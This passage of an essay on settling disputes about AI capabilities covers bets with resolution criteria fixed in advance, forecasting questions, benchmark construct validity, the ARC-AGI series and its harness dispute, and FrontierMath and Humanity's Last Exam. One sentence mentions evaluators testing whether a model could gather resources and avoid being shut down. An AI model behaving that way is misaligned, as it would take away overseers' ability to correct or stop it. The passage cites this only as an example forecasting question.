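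Some of these harms are easier to undo than others. A developer can loosen a filter that proves too strict, just as OpenAI released GPT-2 after a delay, but nobody can recall a model once its files are on the internet. This is a good argument for caution when a precaution is temporary and has few drawbacks. The argument is much weaker for laws, which governments are slow to repeal, and for long pauses in development, which may also delay useful medicines or better defences against hackers.

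## Bets and forecasting questions with criteria fixed in advance

Many arguments about test results happen because people decide what a result means only after seeing it. A bet makes them decide beforehand, since people usually want to know what would make them lose before they put up money. A forecasting question can do the same without the money. Both need resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling the bet or question.

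### What a usable criterion needs

| Element | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A named task | Each side has a different test in mind |
| A pass mark | A score of 70% looks like success to one side and failure to the other |
| Conditions, such as tools, cost and attempts | One side counts a success that took a thousand tries |
| A date | The prediction can never turn out wrong |
| A judge | The two sides disagree about the result and nobody can decide |
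| A rule for flawed tests | The loser finds a fault in the test and refuses to pay |

A short agreement can fix a bet's criteria in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, on terms that Caplan published in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, Caplan marks the answers as he would a student's, and Barnett wins if it earns an A on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an earlier midterm. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

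Even a bet on official statistics needs careful rules. In August 2026 five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, staked a total of $300,000 on whether US output per person will grow by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) specifies the data series and measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will use the government's third estimate. Only humans count as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. The parties have not yet chosen an arbiter. Despite the title, growth caused by something other than AI would also count.

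### Rewriting "AI cannot really reason"

The claim that AI cannot really reason has none of the six elements. To turn it into a question, one has to ask the person making it what a system without real reasoning would fail to do. Suppose the answer is that it couldn't solve new research problems in physics. The question could then read:

> By 31 December 2027, will a publicly available AI system correctly answer at least 40 of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics? The system may search the literature and run code. For each problem, it gets one attempt, no human hints, and at most $100 of computing. Three physicists whom both sides accept will write the problems and mark the answers. If all three agree that a problem is faulty, they will replace it.

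A critic who had agreed to something like this in 2025 would probably have lost by now. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the results of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. GPT-6 Astra, with tools and without hints, got 98% right at an average cost of under $3. If the pass mark had been 50 out of 50, the same result would have been a failure, so the two sides also have to agree on the pass mark beforehand.

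The new question covers less than the original claim. A critic who thinks models fail at problems without a checkable answer, such as choosing which experiment is worth doing, can propose a question about those instead. But a critic who can't name any task that requires real reasoning isn't making a prediction that a question could test.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks the bet covers. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both accept will decide the outcome.

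Someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* breaks even if the chance of winning is:

a/(a + b)

Brundage needs a 20,000/22,000, or 91%, chance of winning to break even, so the odds suggest that he was very confident. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so little can be inferred about his beliefs, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's views from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

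Four of the tasks come from a list that Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis in 2022 for a bet he offered Elon Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, required AI to do three of five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The later bet leaves out physical tasks and adds some that very few people can do, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. These changes made the standard harder to meet, but no AI had met the old one. Marcus also published the new list twenty months before Astra's release, so he didn't design it to exclude Astra.

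In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". A day later, on 3 September, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any. However, the bet depends on whether the tasks are technically feasible at modest cost (for example, $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task), not on whether anyone has done them. Marcus and Brundage wrote this condition so that a task wouldn't count as a failure merely because nobody had tried it.

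| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | What the judges would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything | No decisive public test | How many films, and how many mistakes to allow |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | No decisive public test | What counts as reliable |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | No decisive public test | How many to check |
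| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra nearly mastered a set of unfamiliar games, with an adapted set-up | Whether those games are varied enough |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No decisive public test | How many to check |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | A machine-checked proof of 17.4 million lines, made with an expert's help | Whether a proof counts, and how to show that ordinary software has no bugs |
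| Write Pulitzer-quality books | No decisive public test | Literary merit |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | No decisive public test | Literary merit |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality discoveries with little human help | Solutions to famous mathematical problems | Whether mathematics counts, and how much people helped |
| Convert published proofs into checkable form | Many formal proofs of the models' own results | Which 20 papers to use |

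Marcus's statement looks weakest for the last task, which originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. After Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns, he and Davis worked out an easier version. The judges would pick 20 papers from different fields that rely only on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or that can be reached with a limited amount of extra reading. The AI would have to convert all 20.

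The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can produce formal mathematics on an enormous scale. But Claude was formalising its own argument and could choose its route, while the bet requires following other people's proofs. OpenAI's October manuscripts are closer to the task, since nearly half came with checkable code as well as a written paper. However, they were also a model's own work, and the others may include papers that the model tried and failed to formalise.

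Requiring 20 out of 20 makes the task much harder than it sounds. If a system succeeds on each paper independently with probability p, it converts all 20 with probability p²⁰. A system that succeeds on 90% of papers would be extremely useful to mathematicians, but it would have only a 12% chance of converting all 20. That chance rises to 54% for a system that succeeds on 97% of papers and 82% for one that succeeds on 99%.

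The task is probably feasible now, at least with ten person-weeks of help, but this is a judgement that running the test could settle. Lean would check the proofs, and mathematicians would need to check only that each formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. Marcus wrote before the October and November results, so he may have been right that nobody had demonstrated the ability, but repeating his statement now as if those results hadn't happened would be misleading.

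The video game task is the next closest. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Astra at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 98.6% with the adapted one. ARC Prize lists the costs as $26,098 and $17,332, far below the bet's limit. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to each task, so the adapted set-up should be acceptable. It is less clear whether the result extends to "almost any" game, including fast ones with realistic graphics.

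Three of the tasks require the AI to avoid making things up, a tendency Marcus regards as a basic weakness of current systems. Their outcome could depend on how much work the judges check. The bet doesn't set the number of legal briefs the AI has to write, for example. If a model invents a case in 2% of its briefs, it has an 82% chance of producing ten clean ones in a row but only a 13% chance of producing a hundred.

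Even if AI does the first six tasks, which are more ordinary, Brundage needs two of the last four. Marcus would therefore still win if a system did seven of the ten, though that would be a remarkable result. The proof task could be one of the two Brundage needs, but the other would have to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery, all of which depend on the judges' opinion. His best argument for the discovery comes from mathematics. The matrix multiplication result, for instance, contradicted what many experts expected, though the judges might still say that the task was about science.

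### Bets that people lost, or tried to settle early

In April 2022 a forum post claimed that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by naming seven milestones, including scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could unload a dishwasher. They bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026. They offered a second bet, at odds of three to one in their favour, for 2030.

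Barnett conceded in March 2023, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, in December. They could have delayed by disputing almost every score on a public benchmark, because their rules excluded any result if some of the test examples had been in the model's training data. Barnett wrote that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality, which wouldn't be very interesting.

His retrospective is a good example of revising one's view of a test while still counting the result. After Minerva's result on MATH in 2022, he downloaded the problems and estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. He had assumed they were much harder because of how others described them. He also realised that the earlier best score of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. This evidence about the test did not depend on Minerva's success, but he still lowered his estimate of his chance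 of winning and kept to the bet. He moved his median date for AI that would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047.

Besiroglu won a later bet. In March 2025 Litt gave him three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt was to judge the quality himself. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026 because he expected AI to write such a paper very soon, though none had yet done so. He had thought that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but models used their enormous knowledge to make up for skills they still lacked. Letting one of the bettors judge the result could have led to a biased ruling, but Litt gave up $750 more than three years before he had to.

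Caplan has been slower to pay. ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm in early 2023. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he first suspected his own blog post had leaked into its training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him it hadn't. He admitted that his general scepticism about new technology had failed him. He later gave the model an exam from autumn 2023, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A.

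After the first A, Caplan changed his mind but didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. That is about right if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam. The chance of at least five out of six is then:

0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 89%

### The dispute over five pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander bet only $100, but his bet caused a longer argument. In June 2022 the image model DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a complicated scene. A reader, Vitor, had written that truly solving this problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. He and Alexander agreed on five image descriptions as the test. One was a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak, in the style of stained glass. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could produce at least one fully correct image out of ten for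 at least three of the five descriptions.

Alexander prematurely declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, after seeing images from Google's Imagen. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested the five descriptions and found that models still fell short. Two and a half years into the bet, the forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that the model succeeded on four of the five, with only four images for each, and still failed on the raven. Alexander claimed the win again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

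The argument then shifted to what the pictures proved. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had a strong case on the specific terms, but denied that AI had mastered putting a scene together from its parts. As a counterexample, he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four times he asked it for a horse riding an astronaut.

Marcus had a point about the bet's limits. A model that gets each image right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 77% chance of managing that for at least three of the five descriptions. So a model that usually got the scene wrong could easily have won the bet. Alexander still deserved his $100, because Vitor had agreed to those terms. Requiring nine correct images out of ten would have better tested whether the problem was solved.

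### Probabilities and a very long Turing test

In early 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared probabilities without staking money. Christiano thought there was less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 16%. AI Forecast Ledger records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42. Their disagreement was part of a larger one over whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt. If we take 8% and 16% as the forecasts, the result favors Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who had thought Christiano's general view twice as likely as Yudkowsky's should now consider the two equally likely. This modest change gave Christiano no reason to abandon his view.

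The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made one of the oldest surviving bets on AI in 2002, when Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their test is much stricter than Turing's five-minute version. Three judges each interview the computer and three human rivals for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the people.

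The bet is still open. These rules have already prevented one possible dispute, because GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations does not count as a win for Kurzweil. An old listing on the prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put AI's chance of passing by the end of 2029 at 63%. The rules also make the test expensive to run, which may be why a bet about conversation could remain unsettled long after machines became fluent.

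### What fixed criteria don't prevent

People often choose a task because it is easy to score. Barnett and Besiroglu used benchmarks partly because people with different theories of AI could agree on them, but most of the benchmarks turned out to be poor measures of what the two cared about. On one programming benchmark, a program could pass every check without being correct. The only milestone Barnett still defended in his retrospective was the dishwashing robot. Its rules were among the longest, and required the robot to be nearly as fast as a person, with an error rate below 1% and data on at least ten dishes. Good criteria for practical work take effort to write, and Barnett said that finding good bets about AI was "really damn hard".

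People can also exploit precise wording. Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets are always trying to catch people out with their resolution criteria. A trader may profit from noticing where a question's wording differs from its obvious meaning, so the price may reflect the wording instead of the event that readers care about. Giving a judge discretion reduces this risk but makes the outcome less predictable. Marcus and Brundage chose broad discretion, which is sensible for books and screenplays but leaves a lot undecided until 2028.

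Odds can also fail to match the disagreement. Someone who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet had to risk $1,500 to win $500, which makes sense only if they think their chance of winning is above 75%. But the post Barnett and Besiroglu were answering had claimed only a probability above 30%, and for a more extreme event, so its author could consistently refuse the bet, as several readers pointed out. Barnett thought he would probably lose, but made the bet because the odds were good enough. Refusing a bet is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe what they say, unless the odds fit the probability they stated.

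Small stakes may not change anyone's behaviour. Marcus and Brundage have each promised to donate their full amount even if they win, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity and faces some embarrassment. Larger stakes don't help if the other side won't bet. Supporters raised Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk from $100,000 to $500,000, and Marcus later offered to bet $1 million on two of Musk's predictions, but Musk never replied. Money also has little value to someone who expects AI to kill everyone. In a separate bet about the end of the world, Caplan dealt with this by paying Yudkowsky in advance. Yudkowsky will pay him back with winnings if humanity is still here in 2030.

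People can cite a criterion for years without committing to what they would conclude if it were met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, for three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. When the proof came, those people could still decide what it meant. Marcus and Brundage avoided this by agreeing beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, though they didn't say what either would conclude from success on seven.

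### Finding questions that would move both sides

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions whose answers would bring two sides closer together. For such a question to work, the two sides must expect different answers, and at least one must be prepared to change its mind.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will do junior accountants' work within two years, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. They consider two questions about next year: whether a model will score above 90% on a familiar public exam, and whether a model will complete a month of bookkeeping for a real firm without a serious mistake.

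| | Public exam | Month of bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's chance of a yes | 95% | 80% |
| Ben's chance of a yes | 90% | 30% |
| Ann's forecast after a yes, or after a no | 71%, 51% | 80%, 30% |
| Ben's forecast after a yes, or after a no | 20.5%, 15.5% | 50%, 7% |
| Gap after a yes, or after a no | 50.5 points, 35.5 points | 30 points, 23 points |

They start 50 points apart. Both expect the exam question to resolve yes, and that result would leave them as far apart as before. Either answer to the bookkeeping question would bring them much closer, but that question would be harder to score, which helps explain why people so often bet on exams.

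Such questions are hard to find for the largest disagreements. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, such as whether an evaluator like METR would find that a model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one point.

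People can still settle some disputes about AI with evidence. A forecast for 2100 depends on politics, safeguards and decades of further progress, which no test result from the 2020s can resolve. But disputes about what AI will do in the next two years involve fewer steps, so good questions for settling them should be easier to find.

AI may help with the search. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But to tell whether an answer would change someone's forecast, a forecaster has to consider what would follow if something happened. When the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test. If the newest systems do well, Ann and Ben could have an AI screen thousands of possible questions and then decide for themselves which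 to bet on.

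## Tests designed so that a pass has to count

A bet decides who pays, but the loser can still explain the result away if the test had a flaw. The second observer suspected that the accountancy exam's questions had leaked, which cut the likelihood ratio of a pass from 9 to 1.5. Writing new questions and keeping them private would have removed most of the grounds for that suspicion. Designers can remove many such excuses before anyone knows the result, though every precaution has a drawback.

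### Whether a benchmark measures what its makers say

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. A set of school sums has good construct validity for arithmetic but much less for "reasoning". For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences.

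Most of the papers (78%) defined the ability they tested. But the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32% included a human comparison, and 16% used statistical tests or gave margins of error. These figures are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

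The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues cite the AIME mathematics contest, which doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could handle awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format. Following a format is a separate skill, which the reviewers recommend testing on its own.

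### Seven precautions

| Precaution | Excuse it removes | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | The answers had leaked | Outsiders can't look for faulty questions |
| Questions written after the model's training | The model had trained on them | They are only new once, and may differ in difficulty from older ones |
| Generated variants | The model recalled the wording | Developers can generate similar variants and train on them |
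| Unsolved problems with checkable answers | Somebody had already written the answer | A failure means little, and there is no human score |
| Matched human baseline | The task was too easy, or the comparison was unfair | It is expensive, and the result depends on which people take part |
| Fixed harness and budget | The model had special help or endless attempts | A poor set-up can hide an ability |
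| Registered analysis plan | The organisers chose the scoring after seeing the results | They have to report and defend any later change |

Keeping questions private is hard because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, requires companies not to keep the data, but it still calls the set it sends them "semi-private". It has a second, more closely guarded set for contest entries.

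Generated variants worked well for detecting models that had memorised particular questions. They are less useful when a developer has a model invent millions of similar puzzles, checks the solutions by program and trains on the correct ones. Almost nothing in the test is then unfamiliar to the trained model, even though it has never seen any of the questions.

Medicine provides the best evidence for registering an analysis plan. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. They found a benefit in 57% of the trials published before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome, and in 8% of those published later. Part of the drop may have come from comparing against better treatments in later trials, but researchers who can choose among several outcomes after the trial will find more successes.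 An AI developer has similar choices, such as which of several runs to report.

### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system deserves more credit the further a task is from what it already knew and the less knowledge and practice it needed.

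This definition led to a test made up of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that the largest shape turns red. Every puzzle has a different rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting, so knowing a lot of facts helps little.

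| Version | What the test-taker does | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-3: 0% (2020); GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Does the same with rules that need more steps | Best contest entry: 24% (2025) | Best contest entry: 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | Best model: 0.5% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

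The first version lasted five years. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said o3's result meant everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI capabilities. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed, and its top score took 172 times as much computing as a run that scored 75.7%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, attributes the breakthrough to models that reason step by step. Models without that ability still did badly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026.

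In the third version, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish each level, compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% on that level and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A level score can't exceed about 132%, and a game score can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more because a player may get through the first level by luck.

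ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. The baseline comes from the median player among those who finished a level, so anyone who got stuck doesn't affect it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

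*ARC-AGI-3 human baseline now means median, not outlier* reports that ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its baseline, and that switching to the median raised human and AI scores by only about half a point. The revision was minor and ARC Prize explained it publicly, but a baseline needs to specify which humans it represents.

### Does replacing a test every year move the goalposts?

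ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level learning, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". Replacing versions is therefore announced policy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported o3's score and also promised ARC-AGI-2 for the following year.

A critic can fairly say that announcing a habit in advance doesn't make it harmless. If designers look for tasks that AI can't yet do, AI will nearly always do badly on the newest version of the test, even if it is improving quickly. The 0.5% score in March 2026 showed that the designers had found such a task, but it was little evidence of how close AI was to human learning.

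However, replacing the puzzles isn't a goalpost shift on ARC Prize's own terms. ARC Prize never treated a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, and it has kept the same definition of AGI, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, while changing the tests. It also still credits old results, describing o3's score as the arrival of a new ability and Astra's as a major milestone.

There was also some independent reason to replace the older puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI files use the same color code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much of the score came from that training, so it is a better reason to write new puzzles than to dismiss the old scores.

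The stronger criticism is that a moving gap has no defined end point. Chollet offered one in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. We can roughly check progress toward that point by how long each new version of ARC lasts. The first lasted five years. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reported a score of 75% on the second version's public puzzles, well above human level, nine months after launch. The third lasted about six months if Astra's higher score counts. Some of the acceleration is because more developers now aim at these tests, but designers do seem to be running out of tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard.

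The next version could break with the definition. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test the invention of genuinely new ideas. It will continue the series if ordinary people can do the new tasks on first contact, but if only gifted people can, a low AI score will no longer show a gap between machines and typical human learning.

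### The harness dispute

In its April 2026 paper, ARC Prize said it would use no harness for official scores and would give every model the same short prompt. It had good reason to ban software written specially for the games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that Duke University researchers had built. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had designed the harness around a few public games, so part of the 97.1% reflected their own work.

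But "no harness" isn't really an option, because a game takes many moves and some software has to select what the model sees before each one. ARC Prize's software showed the model a record of earlier moves and the notes it had written in its replies. The software discarded the model's private reasoning from before each reply, and once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest parts.

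In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this set-up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure scandalous for a model so good at other things. OpenAI investigated and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The first setting preserved the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. With both enabled, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

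OpenAI wanted a better score, but its explanation is convincing. Its ordinary products use the same settings, so it didn't invent them for this test, and anyone can repeat the experiment on the public games. Without those settings, the model had to work out each game again at every move, with only its own notes to help.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's response. He still ruled out software made for the benchmark, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The article also compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 30.2% appears to come from the semi-private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

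In September, ARC Prize began reporting two scores. One comes from its standard harness, where the model still has to rely on notes it saves, and the other from a "provider adapter" that uses the developer's own memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (reported December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
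| Claude Fable 5.2 (reported December 2026) | 81.2% | Not reported |

These gaps are too large to be luck. With 55 semi-private games, chance in which games were selected would move a score of 62.7% by only about 13 points either way, even if a model solved each game perfectly or not at all. The rise from 62.7% to 70.3% is less certain, although both models presumably played the same games, which makes the comparison more precise. ARC Prize also ran each set-up only once, and Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%) on the standard harness.

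The standard score compares models that all have the same minimal memory. It also shows how well a model can decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way, and neither Astra model could do so reliably.

The adapter score measures how well the product works with its normal features switched on, which is what a customer wants to know. It is also the fairer comparison with people, because the human players had no notepad or programming tools but could remember their earlier moves. With the adapter and the highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The higher score is also the better starting point for assessing risk, because a user with bad intentions can switch on the same features.

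Measuring progress between models requires keeping the harness the same. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the most widely shared scores, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an enormous rise. Constantin's title goes too far, because changing the model added 55 points on the same harness, while changing the harness added 37 points to Astra's score.

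ARC Prize could have prevented most of the argument by writing down a few rules in April. One was the rule Chollet gave in July, which allows general features available to every customer but not features made for the test. Another would have specified which score decides whether a model has beaten the benchmark. The April paper did set a pass mark, human-level efficiency on private games the model hasn't seen before, and ARC Prize says Astra cleared it. A strict reader could reply that Astra did so only under conditions the paper had excluded from the official leaderboard. The change favoured Astra, but it was justified because OpenAI's experiment had shown independently that the old set-up hid an ability.

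ARC Prize should also have settled the effort level and the budget. Its testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet all twelve of its published runs of Astra on the semi-private games cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. In the same policy, ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games than on the public ones, while the April paper describes the public games as easier. ARC Prize watches the difference between scores on the two sets for signs of a leak, which only works if everyone knows what the difference should normally be.

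### The contest results of December 2026

The ARC Prize contests have clearer conditions than the leaderboard because money depends on them. In 2024, ARC Prize promised to keep its grand prize open until somebody produced an efficient, open-source program that scored 85%. OpenAI's o3 exceeded that score on the first version of the test, but it wasn't eligible because it used a huge amount of computing and OpenAI didn't publish it. ARC Prize then moved the grand prize to ARC-AGI-2, a harder test, before anyone had met the full conditions on the first.

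On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The winning programs run offline and their code is public, so outsiders can check them for shortcuts, which they can't do with Astra.

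Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible entry to score 100%, and no one has claimed it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% but isn't eligible, because entries must be open source. The unclaimed prize therefore isn't evidence that AI can't master the games.

### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to rule out both recall and lucky guesses. Most of its problems are private, and each answer is a number or other object that a program can check. The best models solved under 2% of the problems when the benchmark appeared in November 2024.

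The following month OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and later confirmed that the company had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch AI, admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check whether OpenAI had an unfair advantage.

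OpenAI's access was a good reason to check its scores, but it doesn't explain the general trend. Google didn't have that access, and its Gemini 3 Pro scored about 38% in late 2025, close to the best OpenAI model. The harness and computing budget also affected scores. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but the model, the computing budget and the set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test.

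Humanity's Last Exam had a different weakness. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected very hard questions from experts in many fields and kept those that leading models got wrong. When the exam appeared in January 2025, leading models scored below 10%, partly because of this selection.

Choosing questions this way also favors faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly will seem to fail if the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models appear to fail all 5 and do fail a fifth of the other 95. The test will then contain 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones, so 21% of its questions will be faulty.

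In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Replacing the faulty questions was justified, and both a critic of AI and a developer could support it. The same faults in a private exam might have gone uncorrected for much longer, since FutureHouse could check the answers only because they were public.

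### A form for registering a capability claim

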